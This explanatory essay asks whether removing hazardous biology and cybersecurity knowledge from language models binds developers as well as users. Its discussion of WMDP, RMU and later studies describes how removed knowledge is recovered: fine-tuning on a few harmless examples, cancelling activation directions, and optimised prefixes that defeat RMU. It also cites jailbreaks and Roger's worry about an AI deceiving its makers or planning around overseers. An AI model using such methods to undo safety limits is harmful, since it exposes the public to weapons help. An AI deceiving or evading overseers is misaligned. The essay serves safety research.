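# Does removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model bind everyone, including its developer?

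## Who counts as a principal, and what each one holds

Some of what large language models learn from their training text could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train the model to refuse to give such help. A more ambitious approach is to remove the knowledge, so that the model cannot help even someone who gets past the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for removing it from finished models. They acknowledge that virologists and security professionals have honest uses for the same knowledge, so they suggest that a developer serve the altered model to everyday users and the unrestricted base model to people it has approved.

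The model then exists in two versions, one from before the removal and one from after. If the removal works, it constrains the everyday user, who has the later version, but not the approved virologist, who works with the earlier one. It is hard to see how it constrains the developer, which has both versions on its servers and decides who is approved. A *principal* is any person or body whose purposes a model can serve, and a principal is *downstream* if it receives the model, or access to it, from the developer after the removal. The question is then whether a removal binds every principal or only the downstream ones.

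Whether removal binds the developer matters because much other safety work gives the people in control more power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment techniques, which make an AI system try to do what its designers or users want, also increase what those people can do with it, because they can't carry out a plan with a system they can't steer. Removal is presented as a way to limit them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want "capability control", meaning hard limits that hold in any context, to be a goal separate from alignment. Their example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which should not be available in any context. Such a limit ought to hold no matter who is asking, including the people who built the model.

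### Weights, training and release

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine what it knows and does. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy the model, run it and train it further. The weights get most of their content in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while their fine-tuning runs used 305 million, about one eighteen-hundredth as much. The models were small, and the team did not try to make them competitive.

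In a *closed* release, the developer keeps the file and sells access to the running model, often through an API, which lets customers' software send it requests. In an *open-weight* release, anyone may download the file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

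### Where a limit can sit

A developer can try to keep a model from helping with weapons by changing its training data, its weights, its trained behaviour, or the system around it.

*Pretraining data filtering* means leaving hazardous material out of the data a model first learns from. O'Brien and colleagues made a list of telltale terms and, in their strictest version, removed every document that matched the list, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The resulting model never learned most of that material, but the developer now has the material sorted into a separate set.

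*Unlearning* changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It uses a *forget set*, the material the model should lose, and a *retain set*, material on which it should perform as well as before. Li and colleagues' method disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. On harmless text, it keeps that activity close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. To check the result, they wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to the dangerous knowledge, so that the test itself reveals little of it. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help someone do harm, but one with a high score may still be unable to use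 what it knows.

The frozen copy contains the model's original weights, from before the removal, and the method needs them to run. A developer that unlearns this way therefore still has, at least for a while, a model with the hazardous knowledge it is trying to remove.

The post *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that falls between filtering and unlearning. During training, it steers each category of sensitive knowledge into its own small group of added weights, called a module. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of the model's virology knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, explains that a developer can also keep the module for a deployment it trusts, so four modules give sixteen configurations of one model. Anthropic has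 not used the technique in any production model. The full paper, also titled *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), explicitly presents the technique as a way to give different users different capabilities. It treats separately trained models for different users as the gold standard of access control, and modules as a cheaper way to get near it.

*Trained refusals* leave the knowledge in the model. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, but a user may find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the answer anyway. *Outside filters* are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns, leaving the model itself unchanged. The developer may also vet customers before serving them. Unlearning is harder to classify than its name suggests, because it may suppress knowledge or remove it. *Suppressed* knowledge is still in the weights but does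 not show in ordinary use, while *removed* knowledge is no longer there to recover. In experiments, much of what is called unlearning turns out to be suppression.

### Six principals

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung divide the people who might misuse a model into users and designers. They count anyone who steals the weights as a designer, since a thief can retrain the model just as its makers can, and they place customers who can fine-tune it close to designers. This division is enough for their purposes but too coarse for removal, because a person can have the weights and still lack the knowledge the developer removed from them. This section therefore goes through the principals in order of what they hold.

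The *user with prompts only* can do nothing but send text to the model. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which proposes switching sensitive parts of a model on or off with each request, assumes this kind of adversary. The adversary controls the text of requests, can adapt it from one attempt to the next and may pose as a person with privileges, but cannot alter the weights, the software, the machine or the policy on who may use what. The scheme assumes that all of these can be trusted. Whoever runs the system controls them, so the scheme places no limit on its operator, and the paper does not claim that it does.

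The *customer who may fine-tune* sends training examples to the developer, which trains a copy of the model on them and serves the result. The model file never leaves the developer's machines, but Casper and colleagues point out that several published demonstrations of tampering used services of this kind. They also list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the developer run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the customer can use the model, which would remove any hazardous knowledge the customer had added.

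The *holder of released or stolen weights* can run the model on their own hardware without outside filters, and can fine-tune it for as long as they have the money and patience. Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model resists thousands of steps of further training, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They do not know how much the need to obtain suitable data would slow an attacker.

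Still, a downloader has only the altered version. A thief may do better, because an intruder inside the developer's network might be able to take the original, if it exists. Unlearning the model that customers use offers no protection if the original is stolen. Such a theft is plausible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note severe breaches at the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft.

An *employee* is the hardest to place because access varies by job. Someone in sales may hold no more than a customer does. An engineer who maintains the authorisation policy in a scheme like *Policy-Masked Private Experts* has a trusted role in the scheme and could authorise herself. Most employees lack the authority to order a large training run, so an employee acting alone depends mainly on files that already exist.

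The *developer's leadership* has that authority, along with the altered weights, the filtered-out documents and the originals if the company kept them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that developers do not currently exempt themselves from their models' refusals. GPT-4, for example, resists harmful requests even from its own designers. But the developer trained the model to behave this way and can reverse that with more training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the arrangement unstable because it depends on the designers' good will or on someone else's tight control of them.

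The last principal is a *state that can compel the developer*. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government direct private companies for national defence. That could have forced Anthropic to adapt its model without built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

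Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, as Mondaq's legal commentary *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* recounts. In September a federal appeals court let the resulting exclusion from military contracts stand, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute was over mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so it concerned terms of use and trained behaviour. Nobody was demanding that Anthropic restore knowledge it had removed. The episode is evidence that a government will threaten compulsion, but it doesn't show what compulsion would achieve if the knowledge had been removed. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security customers. In that case too, a favoured principal received a less restricted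 version, and it did so by agreement.

The table sets out what each principal can normally reach.

| Principal | Altered weights | Hazardous data | Original weights | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with prompts only | No | What they can find | No | No |
| Customer who may fine-tune | Can change a copy, cannot take it away | What they can find | No | The fine-tuning service only |
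| Holder of released or stolen weights | Yes | What they can find | No, unless released or stolen too | No; must build or rent one |
| Employee | Depends on role | Depends on role | Depends on role | Rarely for a large run |
| Developer's leadership | Yes | Yes, if kept | Yes, if they exist and the company kept them | Yes |
| State that can compel | Through the developer | Through the developer, perhaps also its own | Through the developer | Through the developer |

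### Recovery cost

Whether a removal binds a principal depends on the resources the principal would need to recover the capability, as well as on what it already holds. Researchers have no standard measure of those resources; Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort among the measures in use. The working definition below was made for this question and not taken from the literature.

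There are four routes back to a removed capability. A principal can fetch the original weights. It can fine-tune the altered model until the capability returns. It can leave the weights alone and supply the missing knowledge at the time of use, by pasting in documents or connecting a search tool. Or it can train a new model without the removal. Each route has a price in data, computing, skill and time, and the price depends on who is paying. The *recovery cost* for a principal *p* is the price of the cheapest route open to it:

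recovery cost(*p*) = min { fetch(*p*), fine-tune(*p*), supply(*p*), train anew(*p*) }

A route closed to *p* counts as requiring infinite resources. Only the route that requires the fewest resources matters, so closing three routes does not stop a principal who can use the fourth.

The other half of the definition is a baseline, which is what it would cost *p* to get the same capability from books, hired experts or its own research instead of the model. A removal binds *p* to the extent that the recovery cost approaches this baseline. When the two are equal, the model gives *p* no advantage in the hazardous task. O'Brien and colleagues say in a footnote that a model probably adds little when a person can feed it what a search tool finds, because the person could have used the search tool directly. An easy supply route is therefore a serious gap only if the model does something with the documents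 that the person could not easily do alone.

Training one of that study's models from scratch takes 550 billion tokens. The fine-tuning attack took 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text and about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and the filtered models substantially resisted even that. Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was easier, and the same models did well on questions about biological threats when given the passage containing the answer. But the easiest way to get an unfiltered model is to download one, since O'Brien and colleagues published both versions so that others could compare them. With the unfiltered version online, the filtering binds nobody, however well it withstands fine-tuning. That does no harm with small research models. But a developer that keeps the unfiltered original of a far more capable model can likewise get around the filtering in private, by copying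 the original from its own storage.

A week of computing and a virologist's training have no common unit, so in practice one can often rank the resources needed for recovery but seldom put a figure on them. The baseline also moves. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six to twelve months. Once a comparable model without the removal is free to download, the baseline drops for everyone, and a removal can then count as binding simply because the model it protects no longer offers an advantage. The definition tracks only the advantage that one particular model gives a principal, not how safe anyone is.

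Principals who can easily recover a removed capability may also be few. Siddiqui and colleagues defend removal on roughly these grounds, arguing that making a capability harder to extract is worthwhile because most realistic attackers have limited resources. They concede that removal may not stop an adversary with unlimited resources and unrestricted access to the weights and training data. The developer has that access, though not unlimited resources.

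## The view that removal binds everyone who uses the model

A model that refuses harmful requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who can get it to stop refusing can obtain that knowledge. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher posting as scasper, says he stopped keeping notes on every paper about jailbreaking leading models because there were too many. In one of those papers, a jailbreak got GPT-4 to give bomb-making instructions. He also cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training, and even harmless examples weakened it.

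If the knowledge is gone, safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which a user could corrupt. Li and colleagues argue that a user may jailbreak an unlearned model and still get nothing dangerous, because the model lacks the knowledge. A terrorist and an employee of the developer who type the same question get the same useless answer.

The argument has three premises. First, a model can give out only what its weights hold, what it reads in the prompt, and what it can work out from the two. Second, removal takes the hazardous knowledge out of the weights. Third, the weights are the same for everyone who uses the model. It follows that nobody can get the knowledge from that model unless they supply it themselves or the model works it out. But this conclusion covers only one set of weights. Removal binds everyone, including the developer, only if everyone is confined to that set, and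 none of the premises supports that.

### Limits that hold in any context

Siddiqui and colleagues don't think alignment can provide the hard limits they want, because alignment depends on context. An answer that is appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, so an aligned model has to take the setting into account. It usually has to rely on the user's description of that setting, which attackers exploit by presenting harmful requests as educational. Lying about the context wouldn't help them get around a limit that ignores it.

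One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would withhold dangerous help anyway, so a separate limit would be redundant. The reply is that a model which relies on context remains open to reframed prompts, so it needs an absolute prohibition as a backstop. This is a good reply when the attacker is a user with a cover story, which even a well-meaning model can't check, but it doesn't apply to someone who can retrain the model and so doesn't need a cover story.

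"Any context" therefore covers whatever a person might put in a prompt, but not who runs the model. Siddiqui and colleagues count changes to data and weights as forms of capability control, along with filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and rules on which tools it may use. The operator can switch off the filters, monitoring, and tool rules, as can anyone who downloads the weights. For open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues therefore put most trust in controlling the training data.

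They also cite evidence that unlearned knowledge can re-emerge, and they list certifying that a capability is absent, rather than just hidden, as an unsolved problem. Their paper is an argument about what developers should aim for, and they don't claim that anyone has achieved it.

### What Casper and Roger would remove

Casper's post starts from a broader principle, that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its job requires. He calls this *scoping* and distinguishes two kinds. Passive scoping works like a whitelist and leaves a model incapable of anything outside its intended task. Active scoping works like a blacklist and removes particular capabilities, such as knowledge of virology. He wants scoping to protect against both misuse and failures that nobody foresaw before deployment, since a model without a capability can't use it in an unforeseen way.

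He describes how a well-scoped model should behave, using the example of a model scoped to be useless for bioterrorism. It should pass a school biology exam but fail a test on making new pathogens, even when the examiner uses a rarely written language or a jailbreak. It should still lack the knowledge after fine-tuning on small amounts of relevant data, and its internal states shouldn't reveal it. Ideally, the model should be of no help even to someone who pastes in the relevant papers.

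If a model met this standard, someone who could only prompt it would not be able to recover the removed knowledge, and neither would a customer with a small fine-tuning budget. But the standard only covers small amounts of data. It doesn't cover a developer with a large collection of hazardous text and its own computing cluster, and scasper doesn't suggest that it does. He also doubted that the usual methods would meet even this standard. He read the evidence as showing that fine-tuning adds something like a thin wrapper around abilities learned in pretraining, so he expected unlearning by fine-tuning to work poorly.

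Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, sets a stricter test of removal. A tester fine-tunes the model on some of a set of unrelated facts it should have lost, then checks whether it recovers the others. If it does, the method had not removed them. He reports that the methods he and Aghyad Deeb tried on knowledge from pretraining fell well short, so his case rests on what removal would achieve if it worked.

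Roger's main worry is an AI system that tries to take power for itself. He would remove knowledge of biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory. He would also remove knowledge of known software vulnerabilities, persuasion techniques and how a misaligned system might deceive its makers, except in models that do defensive work. A system would find it hard to threaten people with a bioweapon if it knew no biology, and hard to plan around its overseers' countermeasures if it didn't know what they were. Removal would therefore also limit a model that acts on its own, without anyone asking it to.

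Roger says removal can't stop someone from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use. A model that is allowed to help students with hacking competitions can help criminals with the same skills. Removal also can't stop a model from rediscovering the missing information or reading it in a prompt, and a more powerful model will do more of both. Roger therefore doesn't expect removal to contain a radically superintelligent system, but he expects it to help when AI systems are first becoming very dangerous and very useful.

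The exceptions for defensive work affect who is bound. Roger imagines a developer that trains a model and derives variants from it, some with a given body of knowledge and some without. The developer holds all of them and chooses which to run. This suits Roger's purpose because he wants to protect the developer. Removal may still do everything he asks of it if the developer can reverse it at will, as long as the model can't.

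### A test built from neighbouring knowledge

Casper had asked for standard benchmarks, and WMDP supplied one for hazardous knowledge the following year. Li and colleagues later cut it from 4,157 questions to 3,668. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Writing the set cost over $200,000.

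Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands so that the test would reveal little hazardous information. The safest band is general science, and the most dangerous is instructions for weapons. The questions come from the middle band, and each concerns a precursor to something hazardous, a component of it or a closely related topic. For instance, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the questions concern finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks, which is often the hardest stage for an attacker. Li and colleagues plan to measure and remove knowledge in the middle band, and they expect this to remove the most dangerous knowledge too.

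At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more checked the biology and chemistry questions specifically for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. The screening removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them for a private check. One of their models scored about the same on these questions as on the public biology set, both before and after unlearning. That supports using the public questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, though only for one model, and the 122 questions came from the same drafting process as the public ones. An independently written test of the dangerous knowledge might give a different result.

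Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised an answer from an open-access paper without understanding it, and that WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model would give practical help in planning an attack. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

### How the unlearning method works

Their method is called *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to respond to hazardous text with activations that the later layers can't use.

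Training changes one copy of the model and compares it with the frozen original. The method picks a random direction **u**, a vector of length one, and multiplies it by a constant *c* to make a target far from where activations normally lie. The target stays fixed throughout training.

The training copy then reads a passage from the forget set. At one chosen layer, the method measures how far the activations are from the target. Next, both copies read a passage from the retain set, and the method measures how far apart their activations are. Writing *h*(*t*) for the training copy's activations on token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) for the frozen copy's, the two losses are:

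forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖ *h*(*t*) − *c* · **u** ‖²

retain loss = average over harmless text of ‖ *h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*) ‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The double bars with the square denote squared distance, which is calculated by subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The coefficient *α* sets how much damage to harmless text counts toward the total. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the total smaller, alternating between biology and cybersecurity. In practice, changing three layers is enough.

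An example with invented numbers shows what *α* does. Suppose each token has only two activations, and the target *c* · **u** is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A harmless token is at (2, 1) in both copies, so its retain loss is zero and the total loss is 61.

Suppose training could change the weights in one of two ways. The first moves the hazardous token to (5, 7) and the harmless one to (2.1, 1.2), which lowers the forget loss to 2 and raises the retain loss to 0.05. The second moves the hazardous token to (6, 8) and the harmless one to (2.3, 1.4), for a forget loss of 0 and a retain loss of 0.25. If *α* is 100, the total losses are 7 and 25, so training favors the first change. If *α* is 1, they are 2.05 and 0.25, so training favors the second, even though it does more harm to ordinary text.

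The direction is arbitrary. An earlier version pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from making the activations larger. Later layers seem unable to process oversized activations from an early layer. The total loss doesn't measure whether the model still has the facts in its weights. RMU is a fine-tuning method, the kind Casper doubted, but it acts on the model's internal activity and not only on its answers, which is closer to what he hoped for.

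The biology forget set contains the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget set contains passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training doesn't use the questions themselves. The retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, which was less likely to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

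### What the model lost

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open-weight models that were among the best of their size at the time but are all well behind today's models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, including virology and computer security.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
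|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Yi-34B's score on the biology questions fell from about 50 points above guessing to about 6 points above it, while its general knowledge score fell by only 2 points. The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. One left the model's biology score at 59.5 while cutting its general knowledge score to 44.7 and ruining its ability to hold a conversation.

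The last two columns show the side effects. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, yet after RMU the two smaller models did little better than guess at them. The method uses only Wikipedia text to represent what should stay, so it can't separate ordinary virology from hazardous virology. Its precision varies by subject. In a separate trial on Zephyr-7B, unlearning economics reduced the model's econometrics score by about 4 points, but unlearning law reduced its jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 37.0.

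Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability. TIME reported that they considered dangerous knowledge harder to separate from ordinary knowledge in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and potentially less damaging. They have a similar reservation about cybersecurity, where defenders need most of what attackers know. They see biology as the best candidate, since it includes some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that honest users would hardly miss.

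This loss is part of binding everyone. Developers can try to train a model to refuse a terrorist but help a medical student, whereas a model without the knowledge can't provide it to either.

Low scores alone don't establish that the knowledge is gone, so Li and colleagues tried to get it back. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, but it did only slightly better than chance. They then used an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a question. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but was still producing gibberish against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried this on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, which is very little evidence about what a patient attacker could do.

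The third attempt succeeded. The researchers unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, the documents RMU had used to identify what to remove. Its score recovered. Any developer that unlearns this way must first collect such documents, so it has what it needs to reverse the removal before it begins.

### How far the founding paper goes

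Li and colleagues conclude from the probes that RMU does more than hide the information superficially, but they also allow that, because it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The fine-tuning result favours the second reading, and later experiments on recovering unlearned knowledge have pursued it much further.

Their practical recommendation doesn't depend on which reading is right. They advise companies that keep their weights private and sell access to run unlearning immediately before serving the model. They don't try to defend against fine-tuning after unlearning, reasoning that such a company can always unlearn last, even after a customer's fine-tuning.

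They claim far less for open-weight models. Unlearning before release would stop people from using the hazardous knowledge without modifying the model, but they say malicious actors could easily reintroduce it. The Center for AI Safety, which led the work, gave the same warning to a general audience in AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* and urged developers to consider it before releasing new models.

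The modest claim is that a company that controls its own model can keep customers from extracting certain knowledge, even if they jailbreak it. The experiments give this some support, though the attacks were few and the models were small. It would be a real gain if it held for the models people use now. Li and colleagues expect the benefit to come mainly from reducing the number of malicious people with both the skill and the access to do serious harm, and low-skilled attackers are the most likely to depend on a commercial service.

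The strong claim is that removal binds the company as well. Li and colleagues don't make this claim, and their proposal to give approved users the unrestricted base model is incompatible with it. The proposal also conflicts with the kind of limit that Siddiqui and colleagues describe. If detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier is out of bounds in every context, it is out of bounds in a vetted virologist's laboratory too. A company that keeps a capable model for her has instead set a rule about access, which may be sensible but which someone has to administer.

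The modest claim also depends on there being someone whom the removal does not bind. Unlearning can defend against a customer's fine-tuning only if the company inspects the fine-tuned model, holds the forget set and has the authority to run the removal again. A company in that position can also choose not to run it.

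## The view that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it

Removal binds every user of a model only if the hazardous knowledge leaves the weights. In 2024 three research teams tested this and found that most unlearning only suppresses the knowledge. On this view unlearning barely binds anyone who can fine-tune the model, because a little further training, often on harmless text, brings the knowledge back. An unlearned model is then much like one trained to refuse, except that it gives wrong or garbled answers instead of declining.

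Most of the experiments use RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, or one of two methods that work on the model's output. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each token of a text more probable. *Gradient ascent* makes each token of the forget set less probable, and it can easily ruin the whole model. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a gentler method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and limits how hard training can push against them.

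### Harmless text brings the knowledge back

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who can fine-tune an unlearned model, on their own machines or through a service. The attacker has neither the original model nor the whole forget set, and may fine-tune on text related to the test questions but not on text that answers them. An earlier study had fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it some questions that those books answer, so nobody could tell whether the model had recalled the answers or learned them again.

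For their main experiment, Hu and colleagues made Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models, unlearn the WMDP texts on biology and cybersecurity. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the general subject of each, and had a GPT model write background paragraphs, making sure none answered a test question. They then asked Zephyr and Llama 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 mark the answers from 1 to 10.

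After gradient ascent, the average mark was 1.27. After fine-tuning on the background paragraphs, it was 6.2, close to the level before unlearning. The team also ran a version on Zephyr-7B in which unlearning trained only a small fraction of the parameters. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered that to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. NPO lowered it to 1, the lowest possible mark, and relearning raised it to 5.08. A language model marked the answers for relevance, so a biologist might still find the recovered answers wrong or useless.

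In a harmless example, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material and then unlearned the material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then fine-tuned it on passages from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger". This kind of recovery worked more than 70 per cent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went further.

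### Ten examples, or no training at all

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning the model on data with little or no relation to that knowledge. Their tester could read and change everything inside the unlearned model and could also consult the original model.

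They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU version that Li and colleagues published, a version unlearned with NPO, and a version trained only to refuse questions on the same topics. The original model answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the altered versions' scores.

| What the tester did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
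|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelled certain directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Put a specially optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. The tests in the last two rows give even stronger evidence, because they didn't change the weights. In the fourth test, the tester compared the activations of the original and altered models, found the directions in which they differed, and removed those directions from the altered model's activations as it ran. The RMU version then did as well as the original.

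The last row also explains why an earlier attack failed. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for a jailbreak against their own RMU model and found none in seven hours. RMU adds noise inside the model once the model detects hazardous text, and the noise makes the usual search fail. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for an opening text that prevents the detection. They tuned it on six questions, and it worked across the test.

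Training on ten harmless examples recovered more hazardous knowledge from the RMU version than from the one trained to refuse, which weakens the case for unlearning. The NPO version held up better than either, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply. But NPO also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points, compared with one for RMU.

### A test that separates hiding from erasing

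A model that regains its score after some fine-tuning may have kept the knowledge or learned it afresh. We can't tell which from the number of training steps, since nobody knows how many each would take. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using the retraining test that Roger also describes in his case for unlearning.

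They begin with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned this. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights it leaves should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols:

I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

Y stands for the true answer, θ for the trained weights, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero if examining every weight would not help someone tell 1948 from 1949.

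Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. To illustrate their method, suppose a model learned from its pretraining text the year in which each of ten made-up villages built its clock tower. The dates follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help with guessing the others. Each date has a multiple-choice question with four options, and the original model answers all ten correctly.

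A developer makes a model unlearn the dates of clock towers in ten villages, and its score drops to two or three out of ten, about what guessing would give. A tester then picks eight of the villages at random, fine-tunes the unlearned model on their dates, and asks about the other two. The training text doesn't mention those two, and the eight dates give no clue to them. If the model reliably gets such held-out dates right, they must have stayed in its weights after the unlearning, and training on the eight must have undone whatever kept the model from giving clock tower dates in general.

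Two questions are too few to prove much, since a guesser gets both right one time in sixteen. So the tester goes back to the unlearned model and holds out a different pair, repeating this until every village's date has been held out. Suppose the model gets nine of the ten held-out dates right. A guesser would do that well about once in 34,000 attempts. If the model gets only two or three right, the dates are probably gone, though they may be hidden in a way that this training can't undo.

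Fine-tuning on all ten dates and then asking about the same ten would not show whether the model had retained them after unlearning, because a model with no prior knowledge of the villages would also answer correctly. The facts must also be independent. If the villages lay along a railway and built their towers in order from east to west, eight dates would narrow down the other two.

Deeb and Roger express the result as a ratio, with both models retrained on the same facts:

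recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on held-out facts

In the example this is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent, if the original still gets all ten right after the same retraining.

In the real experiments, the researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on texts that state wrong answers to each question. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep. They then retrained the model on 628 facts at a time and tested it on 157 others. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method.

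That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovered, because both scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70 per cent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 62. Guessing alone would give 25, so the model has still recovered about 37 of the 45 points that reflect knowledge, or roughly four fifths.

When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates. This suggests that the methods didn't fail just because they had to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

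The results differed for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was under 35 per cent with two of the methods, but stayed high with RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. This was only one dataset, but many unlearning benchmarks also teach a model fictional facts first, so they may make erasure look easier than it is. As a control, Deeb and Roger trained a model that had never seen the birthdays on some of them. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so the training revealed very little about the held-out birthdays.

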